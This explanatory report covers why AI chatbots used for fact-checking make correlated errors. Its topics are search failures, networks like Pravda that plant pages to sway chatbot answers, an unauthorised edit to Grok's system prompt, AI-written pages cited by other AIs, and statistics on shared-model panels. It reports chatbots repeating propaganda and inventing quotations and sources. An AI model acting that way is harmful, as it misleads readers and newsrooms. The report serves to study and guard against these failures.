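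Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't compare what two models were trained on. They can, however, turn off web search through the developer interface and ask both models the same question several times. If both keep giving the same wrong answer, the models probably learned it in training. The question should be open, such as "Who runs PayPal?", and the prompt should allow "I don't know". If the models are instead asked whether a claim is true or false, and neither has any information about the event, they can only guess, and their guesses will match about half the time.

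This test doesn't show which of the two stages of training caused a mistake. The makers of some open-weight models release versions from both before and after the second stage, as Meta did with Llama 2. If only the later version gives the wrong answer, the second stage is the more likely cause. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can make this comparison for ChatGPT or Gemini.

Turning search off is useful even for chatbots that normally search. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. Of the 2,848 answers, 8.8% cited no source, rising to 11.6% for health. They take this as a sign that chatbots sometimes answer from training alone.

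For recent news, though, training matters much less than search. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off search, Grok 4's errors on the 25 US and Canadian questions rose from fewer than one a day to about 12.

### Wrong or missing pages

Two models with nothing in common can still make the same mistake if their searches return the same faulty report. A missing report can also cause shared mistakes, because a model that can't find the right page often answers from a page about something similar.

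Suzgun and colleagues had three LLMs sort the errors in their news test by cause. In 38.8% of cases the model being tested had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right page. All three LLMs assigned the same cause to just over half of the errors, so the shares are approximate, but search failures clearly outnumber all the others.

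The errors in Hindi are the best evidence of a shared cause. Models from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions, such as using the figure for Indian sailors from English pages. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to a common weakness in how the companies' systems search in several languages. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the effect, because the wrong options included near misses that models could choose for different reasons.

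Usmanova and colleagues also tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on claims from four collections, comparing accuracy with no evidence, with pages from a keyword search, and with evidence from annotators. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Claims | Search pages instead of no evidence: small model | Large model | Annotators' evidence instead of search pages: small model | Large model |
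|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked on the open web | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| Biomedical claims by experts | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| Climate posts on social media | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| Climate claims checked on Wikipedia | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

The annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, and the large model gained about as much as the small one. PolitiFact's summaries had a similar effect in DeVerna and colleagues' test. In the third row, which is the most relevant to shared errors, both models used pages from the keyword search and did far worse on social media posts about climate than they had with no evidence. The search had to match informal posts against 394,000 scientific abstracts, which use very different words. This is evidence that bad pages can mislead two models at once, but both models come from Meta, and accuracy scores don't measure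 how many of the same posts both got wrong.

Allaham and Diakopoulos's figures suggest that rival chatbots rarely read the same pages. The four chatbots they studied cited 26,266 different pages between them. Adding up each chatbot's separate total gives 27,264, so at most 998 pages, or about 4%, were cited by more than one chatbot.

That figure probably understates what the chatbots share, because the same page can have slightly different web addresses and different pages can carry the same report. The Next Web notes that chatbots often cite syndicated copies of an article, or AI summaries of it, in preference to the original. Two chatbots could therefore cite different websites and still depend on the same reporter. The chatbots also overlap more in the sites they cite than in the pages. The 25 most cited sites, led by English Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of sites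 appeared only once.

Other audits also find that AI search products differ in the sources they cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) covers 17,211 citations from English-language and Chinese AI search products. Each product relied heavily on a small set of sites, but the set differed between products, and Chinese products rarely cited the selected English sites except technical ones. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found little overlap between the sources in Google's ordinary search results, AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google runs all three.

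Some of these differences come from law and business. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers and has threatened to sue companies that copy its work, so models from companies that respect the block will rarely cite it. Most of the models still reached the right answer through other sites, some of which may have been repeating the BBC.

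Allaham and Diakopoulos asked general questions that thousands of pages could answer. An hour-old rumour may have only a few pages about it, so two chatbots are much more likely to read the same ones. Consistent with this, NPR reports that a working paper by Wack found AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

An editor can test whether the cited pages caused a shared error by giving the same model different evidence. The editor saves the pages that each chatbot cited, turns off search in the developer interface, and gives each model first its own pages, then the other chatbot's, and finally a reliable report. If a model's verdict changes with the pages, the pages are the problem. If it stays wrong even with the reliable report, the model may be relying on its training instead of the evidence. Suzgun and colleagues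 traced 8.2% of all errors, and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, to models overriding the evidence they had retrieved.

The test can miss pages that a chatbot read but didn't cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a chatbot appears to visit from those it cites. The cited page may also not contain the claim. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. If a model gets the claim right when given only the cited pages, the error came from something other than those pages.

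### Pages planted for chatbots to find

A false page can also be deliberate. Germain's hot dog article took one person a day, and governments can publish on a far larger scale. The best-known example is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that the network aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade people directly. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024.

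Some networks of sites try to fill search results and web crawls with false stories. A chatbot that searches for one of these stories can find it on several sites and may treat the repetition as confirmation. Two chatbots may cite different web addresses from the same network, so their answers appear to rest on separate sources. The articles can also end up in training text, where a later model may learn the story and repeat it with search turned off.

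In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven cited the network's articles as sources, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

More recent results from two NewsGuard tests seem to conflict, though the tests differ in several ways. Chatbots did poorly in the January 2026 audit, but a joint test with NPR, published in August, found that they mostly rebutted foreign propaganda and did better than search engines.

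| | NewsGuard audit | NPR and NewsGuard test |
|---|---|---|
| When they asked | January 2026 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Chatbots | 11, including Pi, Le Chat and DeepSeek | The six most used in the United States |
| Subject | 10 false claims spreading online about topics in the news | 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran |
| Comparison | None | Four search engines, and the AI summaries of three |
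| Main figure | Share of answers that repeated the claim: over 28% | Share that debunked the story: about 75% |

The main figures are closer than the headlines suggest. If chatbots debunked about 75% of the stories, they failed to debunk about 25%, not far from the 28% in January. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a direct and accurate reply, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did only some of this as muddled and treated them as failures, so the 25% includes some answers that gave readers a partial warning.

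The better headline comes mostly from the comparison with search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story without questioning it, and by that measure search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Someone who treats "AI search" as one kind of check could miss this large difference between products.

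The age of the stories may also matter. The stories in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had had months to publish on the oldest. NPR and NewsGuard asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true. One of these questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. Models did much worse on Suzgun and colleagues' false-premise questions, but the researchers had just invented those premises, so nobody had written rebuttals of them.

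The NPR test also gives some evidence that planted pages do harm. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. Claude's failed answers included such sites more often than its successful ones. This doesn't prove the sites misled the model, since stories with little reliable coverage would produce both bad sources and bad answers.

Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread a video that imitated the French magazine Le Point and claimed that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. In its answer to the researchers, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in Le Point, which had published no such story. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation. Lawfare describes imitating legitimate media as a growing habit of state propaganda outlets.

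Groups other than foreign governments might also plant pages. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races. ChatGPT used the sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A false claim on these sites could therefore mislead everyone who checks it with ChatGPT, but a second check with Gemini would have a fair chance of exposing it.

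To find a planted source, an editor has to check who is behind a page and, as with any other bad page, test whether it caused the error. The editor could start as NPR did, by comparing the links in the answers it received with several databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media. New sites won't be in any database, so the editor should also look for identical wording across sites, missing reporters' names and sites that began publishing only recently. The editor should then ask the model again with the suspect pages left out. If the wrong verdict disappears, it came from those pages.

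### One owner's change

Before a user types anything, a chatbot usually receives standing instructions, known as the system prompt, from the company that runs it. A change to those instructions reaches every user as soon as the company makes it. A change to the model, the search engine behind it or a filter on its answers can reach them just as quickly. An error introduced this way can affect every user without spreading from page to page.

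The clearest example came in May 2025, when Grok's account on X began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI, the company behind Grok, said someone had altered the reply bot's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and that the change broke company rules. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop staff from changing them without review.

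People noticed quickly because Grok's replies had nothing to do with the posts. An instruction that altered only the answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot, since each user would have seen one plausible reply. Comparing answers with other Grok users wouldn't have helped, because all the answers would have come from the altered bot. Users could have noticed a difference by asking another company's chatbot.

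The edit affected the bot that replies to users on X. X's Community Writer also runs on versions of Grok, but each product normally has its own instructions, so editing the bot's instructions need not affect Community Writer. A change to the underlying model could affect both.

Owners can also correct an error for everyone at once. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them. Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes the ones users report. These fixes help readers but make audits hard to repeat. They may also be narrow, because removing the summary for one reported search doesn't show that a differently worded search would do any better.

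Political pressure on these companies could lead to more such changes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes conservatives' complaints about bias in the main chatbots and liberals' worries about how close technology executives are to politicians. Neither complaint is evidence that a company has changed its chatbot's verdicts.

An editor can detect a change made by a chatbot's owner by asking a fixed set of questions every day and saving the answers with their sources. Full Fact's daily benchmark works this way. One changed answer means little, because chatbots' answers vary from day to day. If many answers on one subject change on the same day while the sources stay the same, the cause is probably in the product. The editor can then ask the same model the same questions through the developer interface, which leaves out the public app's instructions. If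 the wrong answers appear only in the app, its instructions or filters are the likely cause, although its search settings may differ too.

Reading a product's default instructions is better still when the company publishes them. Suzgun and colleagues tested products from four companies and could quote published default instructions only for Grok and Claude.

### AI text as evidence for AI checks

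The causes above can reinforce one another when AI systems write the pages that other AI systems read. Suppose a chatbot wrongly confirms a rumour and a website publishes the answer as an article. A second chatbot then finds the article and cites it to confirm the rumour, although the only evidence is the first chatbot's mistake. If a company later trains a model on that article, the model may repeat the mistake even when it doesn't search the web.

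Allaham and Diakopoulos observed part of this loop. They extracted the text of 19,154 of the pages cited by the four chatbots they studied and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers looked for a disclosure of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none.

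The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The researchers assumed that all 105 were AI-generated but couldn't confirm it. They also didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate. An LLM-written page may be correct, and some of the flagged pages were on government sites.

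The closest match to one AI check feeding another is Factually, a website that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". The chatbots cited 28 of its pages that Pangram flagged. Its homepage includes the caveat that "accuracy is hard", but a reader who sees only the citation wouldn't know that.

News sites also publish AI-written text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of newly published articles, and that the papers rarely said so. On X, a wrong reply from Grok could in principle become evidence for a note that Grok drafts, because the Community Writer can read public posts, including Grok's replies.

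None of these studies traces a mistake from one chatbot's answer to a published page and on to another chatbot's verdict. The idea that errors build up as they circulate is reasonable but has not yet been demonstrated. Germain's experiment showed that chatbots will repeat a false claim from one new page, and nothing suggests that they would treat the page differently if an AI had written it.

To look for the loop, an editor can trace a cited page back to a named person, a document or an original picture, and compare the page's date with the first chatbot answers on the claim. A page that appeared before those answers can't have copied them. If the page came later and has no source of its own, it may only be repeating a chatbot, and the editor shouldn't count it as a second source.

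## When sharing a model does harm

Shared errors aren't always worse than separate ones, because a shared model may make fewer errors in the first place. Suppose a hundred news outlets all check claims with one model that accepts 5% of false claims. Another hundred outlets work independently, and each accepts 10%. For each false claim that reaches them, the two groups compare like this:

| Per false claim | One shared model | Independent outlets |
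|---|---|---|
| Average number of outlets that accept it | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that no outlet accepts it | 95% | About 1 in 38,000 |
| Chance that all hundred accept it | 5% | Practically zero |

Usually between four and 16 of the independent outlets believe any given false claim, so almost every falsehood is published somewhere and most outlets contradict it. The outlets that share a model publish half as many mistakes, but when they're wrong, nobody in the group disagrees.

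Whether sharing a model does more harm depends on how the damage grows as more outlets make the same mistake. If the damage simply adds up, sharing halves it. Sharing does more harm once a claim that all hundred outlets accept causes more than twice the damage of a hundred separate mistakes, because a 5% chance of 200 units of damage equals the 10 units expected without sharing. A wrong date in an obituary won't reach that threshold, but a false report that polling stations have closed might, if no outlet is left to correct it before the vote ends.

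Real outlets are never fully independent, though. Suppose the second group's errors have a correlation of 0.3, and false claims vary in how convincing they are, following the beta distribution, a statistical pattern that *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) uses for AI stock tips. Then about 4.5% of false claims are each accepted by more than half the outlets, but only about one in 50,000 is accepted by all hundred. A majority of this group is wrong together nearly as often as all the outlets that share a model are, and the group still prints twice as many mistakes. Its remaining advantage is that some outlets nearly always reject the false claim.

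### How two firms can lose by sharing a better algorithm

Sharing a model can also do harm without any general failure. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They go in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but if both firms buy it, they get the same list.

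Take an invented case with three candidates who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Every ranking is an imperfect copy of the true order. The firms put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. (The example uses the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the firms and 2.15 for the algorithm.) The average value of a hire is then:

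| Choice | Value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both firms rank for themselves | 6.21 each |
| One firm buys the algorithm's ranking | 6.36 for the buyer, 6.15 for the other |
| Both firms buy it | 6.17 each |

Each firm gains by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it, and both end up with worse hires than if it had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

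The loss occurs because the algorithm's mistakes affect both firms. If its list puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, and this happens 12.9% of the time. When two firms rank candidates themselves, both miss the best one only 11.6% of the time. Each firm is less accurate than the algorithm, but the one that hires second may notice someone the other passed over.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of accuracy the firms have, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result, provided two conditions hold:

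- When two equally accurate, independent rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either list must be better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. A firm hiring second then prefers a fresh ranking to its rival's.
- A firm hiring second must do better after a less accurate rival, because such a rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms. At that level, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather rank for itself. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well using it or ranking for itself against that rival. By the second condition, the firm would do better still if both firms ranked for themselves. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but both still do worse than if neither used it.

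The loss can be small, under 1% in the invented case and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. It occurs only if the algorithm is better than the firms but not much better. With the numbers above, its accuracy on the top candidate must be between about 59.3% and 60.5%. Below that range, at least one firm sometimes keeps its own judgment, and above it both firms benefit from sharing. The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but in another standard model of ranking errors it makes no difference whether the firms share, and in a third a firm can do better by copying its rival's list.

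### What carries over to fact-checking

The loss Kleinberg and Raghavan found when employers share a hiring algorithm doesn't carry over directly to fact-checking, because hiring someone removes that person from the pool, while a hundred outlets can all check the same rumour.

One of the main defences of sharing an algorithm doesn't apply to fact-checking either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Firms also can't all hire the same favourite, so some have to try less obvious candidates. The paper's counterexample is film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor and leave everyone else with nothing. Fact-checking resembles the awards, because any number of claims can get a wrong verdict everywhere.

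Outlets that share a model lose the chance that one of them will catch and publicise an error another missed. This is an inference from the hiring papers, which don't discuss fact-checking. That chance matters in practice because published corrections spread. Full Fact's article on the Ryanair picture, for instance, changed the answer of every chatbot that had called it real. If Full Fact had relied on one of those chatbots for its verdict, it would not have published the article.

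By the same reasoning, most of the benefit comes from the first few outlets that check independently. Suppose 95 of the hundred outlets share the model, which is wrong 5% of the time, and the other five work independently and are wrong 10% of the time. The average number of wrong verdicts per false claim rises only from 5 to 5.25, while the chance that all hundred outlets are wrong drops from one in 20 to one in 2 million. But the five outlets' verdicts have to be noticed among the other 95, and their mistakes have to be unrelated to the model's.

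The hiring model fits better at the earlier step of choosing which claims to check. Staff time is limited, and a second check of one rumour usually adds less than a first check of another. Outlets that avoid duplicating each other's work therefore go down a list of claims much as the firms go down a list of candidates. If the outlets share a claim-finding tool, they can all miss a harmful rumour, just as firms that share a ranking can both miss the best candidate.

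Hedden and Raghavan describe a related failure, which they consider perhaps the most compelling objection to sharing. In their simulation, people choose one after another between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few unlucky early results can make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups with separate records identify the better option more often, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that this holds whenever the process runs long enough. A claim-finding tool that learns from the claims editors pick up could hide a subject from them in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms guard against this by deliberately showing some lower-ranked results.

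They also expect competition to limit the harm, because an awards show that always agreed with the others would lose its audience. An outlet that exposed a rumour everyone else had confirmed would gain attention, but an outlet that checks with the same model has no reason to doubt the shared verdict.

### Whose claims fail everywhere

If every checker makes the same mistakes, the people affected can't go to another checker for a correct result. *Picking on the Same Person* defines a systemic failure as a case in which every decision-maker fails the same individual. Its measure divides how often this happens by how often it would happen if the failures were independent. If three checkers share a model that accepts 10% of false claims, all three accept the same 10%. Three independent checkers with that error rate would all accept only 0.1% of false claims, so the ratio is 100.

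The researchers tested whether sharing training data raises this ratio. Using US census records, they trained three models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from a separate sample of the same survey. Sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, with some exceptions, even though their accuracy hardly changed.

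Experiments from 2022 gave mixed results for shared models. Image-recognition models trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs failed on the same faces more often than models built on CLIP, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up the quirks of a small collection. A common base can therefore reduce shared failures when everyone would otherwise train on the same narrow data. The experiments involved prediction tasks far simpler than fact-checking.

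In fact-checking, the people at risk are probably those about whom little has been written, such as a village councillor or speakers of a language with few news sites. All the models in one news test did worst in Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues ask whether searching, ranking and writing are equally reliable across scripts and regions. Models can also all reject the same true claim. When Grok and Le Chat both said the starving girl from Gaza was in Yemen, anyone who used one to check the other would have dismissed real evidence of what was happening to her.

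Measuring accuracy for each language wouldn't catch all of this. In the census experiment, failures fell on the same individuals much more than on the same racial groups, for which the ratio stayed near 1. A model could get a decent overall score in Hindi and still be wrong about the same few people in every newsroom that uses it.

### How many checkers a panel is worth

A newsroom can also put several checkers on one claim and combine their answers. If each gives a number, such as a 70% chance that the claim is true, averaging cancels errors that point in different directions and leaves the shared ones. For n equally reliable checkers whose errors have an average correlation of r, the average is as precise as one from this many independent checkers:

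effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent checkers (5 ÷ 2.2). This is because the variance of the average of n checkers with correlation r is 1 + (n − 1) × r times what it would be if their errors were independent. However many checkers a newsroom adds, the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r.

| Checkers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.77 |
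|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Panels of AI judges, which grade the work of other models, fall mostly in the middle of this range. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight models, so even when all ten agree, they are equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6. Pairs from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53 and pairs from different families 0.34, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt.

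The last column uses a figure from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that comes from the measure itself, since an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the others. Still, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro also looked for signs that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch and found none, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

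The correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose three checkers each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, so any two both accept 3.7%. If their shared mistakes always involve all three, the majority is wrong on 3.7% of false claims. If the shared mistakes always involve exactly two, the majority is wrong on 3.7% for each of the three possible pairs, or 11.1% in total, which is worse than one checker alone.

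Under the pattern that Zhang uses, the answer is in between, at 7.3%. The majority of five such checkers would be wrong on 6.4% of false claims, compared with 0.9% if the checkers were independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the majority's error rate by putting the effective number into a bell-curve formula. For these five checkers the formula gives 2.2%, about a third of the true figure under that pattern. An editor who has past verdicts would do better to count how often the majority was wrong than to use these formulas.

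*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the experiment closest to fact-checking. Nine models from seven companies classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence supported, contradicted or left open the other, a task much like checking a claim against a source. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. By the effective-number formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same ability.

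Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Kohli estimates that difficult items explain only about 7% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. But a third of the pairs came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the panel's "errors" were answers that many of the 100 people had also given.

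### The case for one good model

When errors are correlated, several weak checkers may do worse than one strong one. Three checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, reach a wrong majority on 7.3% of false claims under Zhang's pattern. A single model that accepts 5% does better. If the three checkers' errors were independent, their majority would be wrong on only 2.8%, which is better than the single model.

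Real panels sometimes beat their best member and sometimes don't. In a second test by Kohli, also with sentence pairs, the best single model scored 84.2% and the panel of nine scored 77.7%. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its 21 members. Kohli used the answer key to identify the best model, but a newsroom has to choose its model in advance and may choose the wrong one.

Sharing a model has a clearer advantage in maintenance. If a hundred outlets use the same model, one repair fixes a fault for all of them, and one audit covers every outlet. Hedden and Raghavan argue similarly that discrimination in hiring is easier to find and remove if every outcome traces back to a single ranking. Sharing also spreads the cost of a good tool, which helps organisations with only a handful of staff.

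However, a fault cannot be repaired until someone notices it. Bing, for instance, withdrew its faulty AI summaries only after NPR reported them. Quick repair therefore helps most where some people still check without the model.

Hedden and Raghavan also describe a shared system that keeps much of the benefit of variety by combining the information that separate systems would have used. In their hiring simulations, with 1,000 candidates and varying numbers of firms, this pooled system chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. A fact-checking service could pool evidence from several search engines and the judgments of several models before giving every newsroom its verdict. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical, since someone has to pay for all the separate work first. Any errors the pooled service still made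 would also reach every subscriber.

### Uniform advice and lost variety

Sharing a tool can lead people to work in less varied ways even when they recognise bad advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 researchers, each making 20 yes-or-no choices about their methods. How well a choice worked depended on up to nine of the others. In each round a researcher could copy a more successful colleague, change one choice and see whether it helped, or ask an AI system. The AI advised on ten of the choices by telling everyone what the most successful researcher was doing.

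This uniform advice reduced the variety of methods by about 25% on average over a run. It improved results only when the AI's ten choices had little to do with the other ten, people consulted it in moderation, and they couldn't explore much on their own. Researchers able to experiment with 15 of the 20 choices often did better at first and worse in the end, because they all settled on a good method before anyone found a better one.

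Picking the advice at random from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the two halves of the problem were nearly separate. Tailoring it to each researcher's other choices helped under a much wider range of conditions. But the tailored AI always had correct information about the researcher's situation and the exact effect of its suggestion, which no existing product has.

The simulated researchers could also tell at once whether advice worked, so bad advice only wasted a turn. Newsrooms rarely find out so quickly that a verdict is wrong. The simulation therefore applies better to fact-checking methods, such as where reporters look for evidence, than to verdicts, and it probably understates the harm. Fazelpour and colleagues expect the harm to be greater in real science for the same reason.

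### Failures that retraining can and can't remove

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer could offer several models that don't all fail together, without collecting more data. It studies the chance that several programs trained to sort inputs into two classes all get the same input wrong.

Whether sharing a model does harm depends on why the model fails. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's internal numbers. If an unlucky choice caused the error, training again on the same data with new random choices will often fix it. For training methods whose answers barely change from one data sample to another, the chance that all the retrained models fail provably shrinks exponentially as their number grows. Suppose one training run gets an input wrong 5% of the time, and two data samples give the same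 answer 99% of the time when the random choices are the same. Three models trained on the same data then all fail at most 0.8% of the time, for at least nine in ten data samples.

Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose one example in 1,000 concerns a small group of people. A random set of 1,000 examples leaves out that group 37% of the time, and every program trained on that set may then make the same mistake about that group. Reducing the risk of leaving the group out to below 1% takes about 4,600 examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method avoids this need for more data.

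They also find that two users can experience failures at the same time less often if each uses a program trained on half the data than if they share one trained on all of it. Each of the two programs may be less accurate than the shared one, so the developer gives up some average accuracy for fewer joint failures, the same tradeoff that the hundred outlets face.

The theorems cover two-way classifiers. Programs built on a common pretrained model, including many chatbots, are largely left for later work. Retraining means building the program again, so it isn't equivalent to asking a finished chatbot the same question three times. When companies train on much the same web text, their models are likely to fail together on subjects missing from that text.

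## Whether editors, raters and readers catch the error

A model's wrong verdict does little harm until an editor publishes it, raters on X approve a note that contains it, or a reader believes it. Any of these people could instead catch the error, usually by checking evidence the model didn't supply.

### Editors

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of newsroom mistakes involving AI for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. In one, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as saying words he never said, because an AI tool had presented a summary of his views as a quotation. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the false quotation ran in print on page A7 and stayed online from 14 April to 1 May 2026, when the paper replaced it with real quotations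 from another speech.

The newspaper failed to check the quotation against a transcript or recording. Its note, which the Columbia Journalism Review reprinted, held the writer responsible: "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." Any editors who handled the story also missed the error. The day after publication, a reader wrote on Bluesky that they had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the words. The newspaper corrected the story 16 days after that post.

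The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist. Its check of the author's identity failed, and nothing seemed wrong until the supposed writer sent an invoice under a different name. Tobitt notes that Wired had caught a fake freelancer in the same way a year earlier.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a third failure. A writer for the technology site Ars Technica, who was ill and rushing to finish, quoted ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post as the blogger's own words. The article had two bylines, and the site had a rule against publishing AI-generated material, but neither prevented the mistake. The site withdrew the whole article.

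In the New York Times and Mississippi cases, information from outside the text (a set of speeches and a name on an invoice) exposed the error. Reading the copy more closely would probably not have helped, because invented quotations and columns read like real ones. If an editor at the Times had asked the same AI tool to confirm the quotation, it could easily have returned the same words.

Some mistakes that any attentive reader could catch still get published. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that evening roundups the Sacramento Bee published with an AI tool have mixed up the days of the week. Editors may give routine copy less attention.

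These cases concern invented quotations, a fake author and small errors, not wrong verdicts on claims. They include only mistakes that somebody found, so they can't show how often editors miss one. When everyone accepts the same wrong verdict, the mistake is particularly unlikely to appear among them, because nobody has a reason to report it.

### What a "helpful" rating measures

On X, volunteers rate each proposed Community Note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's algorithm doesn't take a simple average. It explains each rating as a sum of parts:

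predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm sets all these numbers together to fit past ratings as closely as possible. It isn't given the raters' politics, but the viewpoint number mostly separates left from right. A note's score is the approval that remains after the algorithm removes the part that comes from raters and the note leaning the same way. The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. X displays a note if its score is high enough.

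Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. On the first, 90% of the left and 30% of the right choose "helpful", or 78 people in total. On the second, 70% of each side do, or 70 people. A simple vote would favour the first note. The algorithm in effect estimates the chance that a rater in the middle would choose "helpful", which is about 60% for the first note and 70% for the second, so it favours the second.

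This is a good defence against one side voting its own claims through, but the calculation doesn't take into account whether the note is true. Raters often reject accurate notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes an AI note which correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany. The post was about the discussion at the conference, and raters judged the note unhelpful.

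The more important failure here is a false note that convinces both sides. It gets the same score as a true one because the Community Notes algorithm treats agreement between people who usually disagree as a sign of quality. That works if they reached their views separately, but if raters on the left and right both look up the claim with Grok, they may agree only because they consulted the same source.

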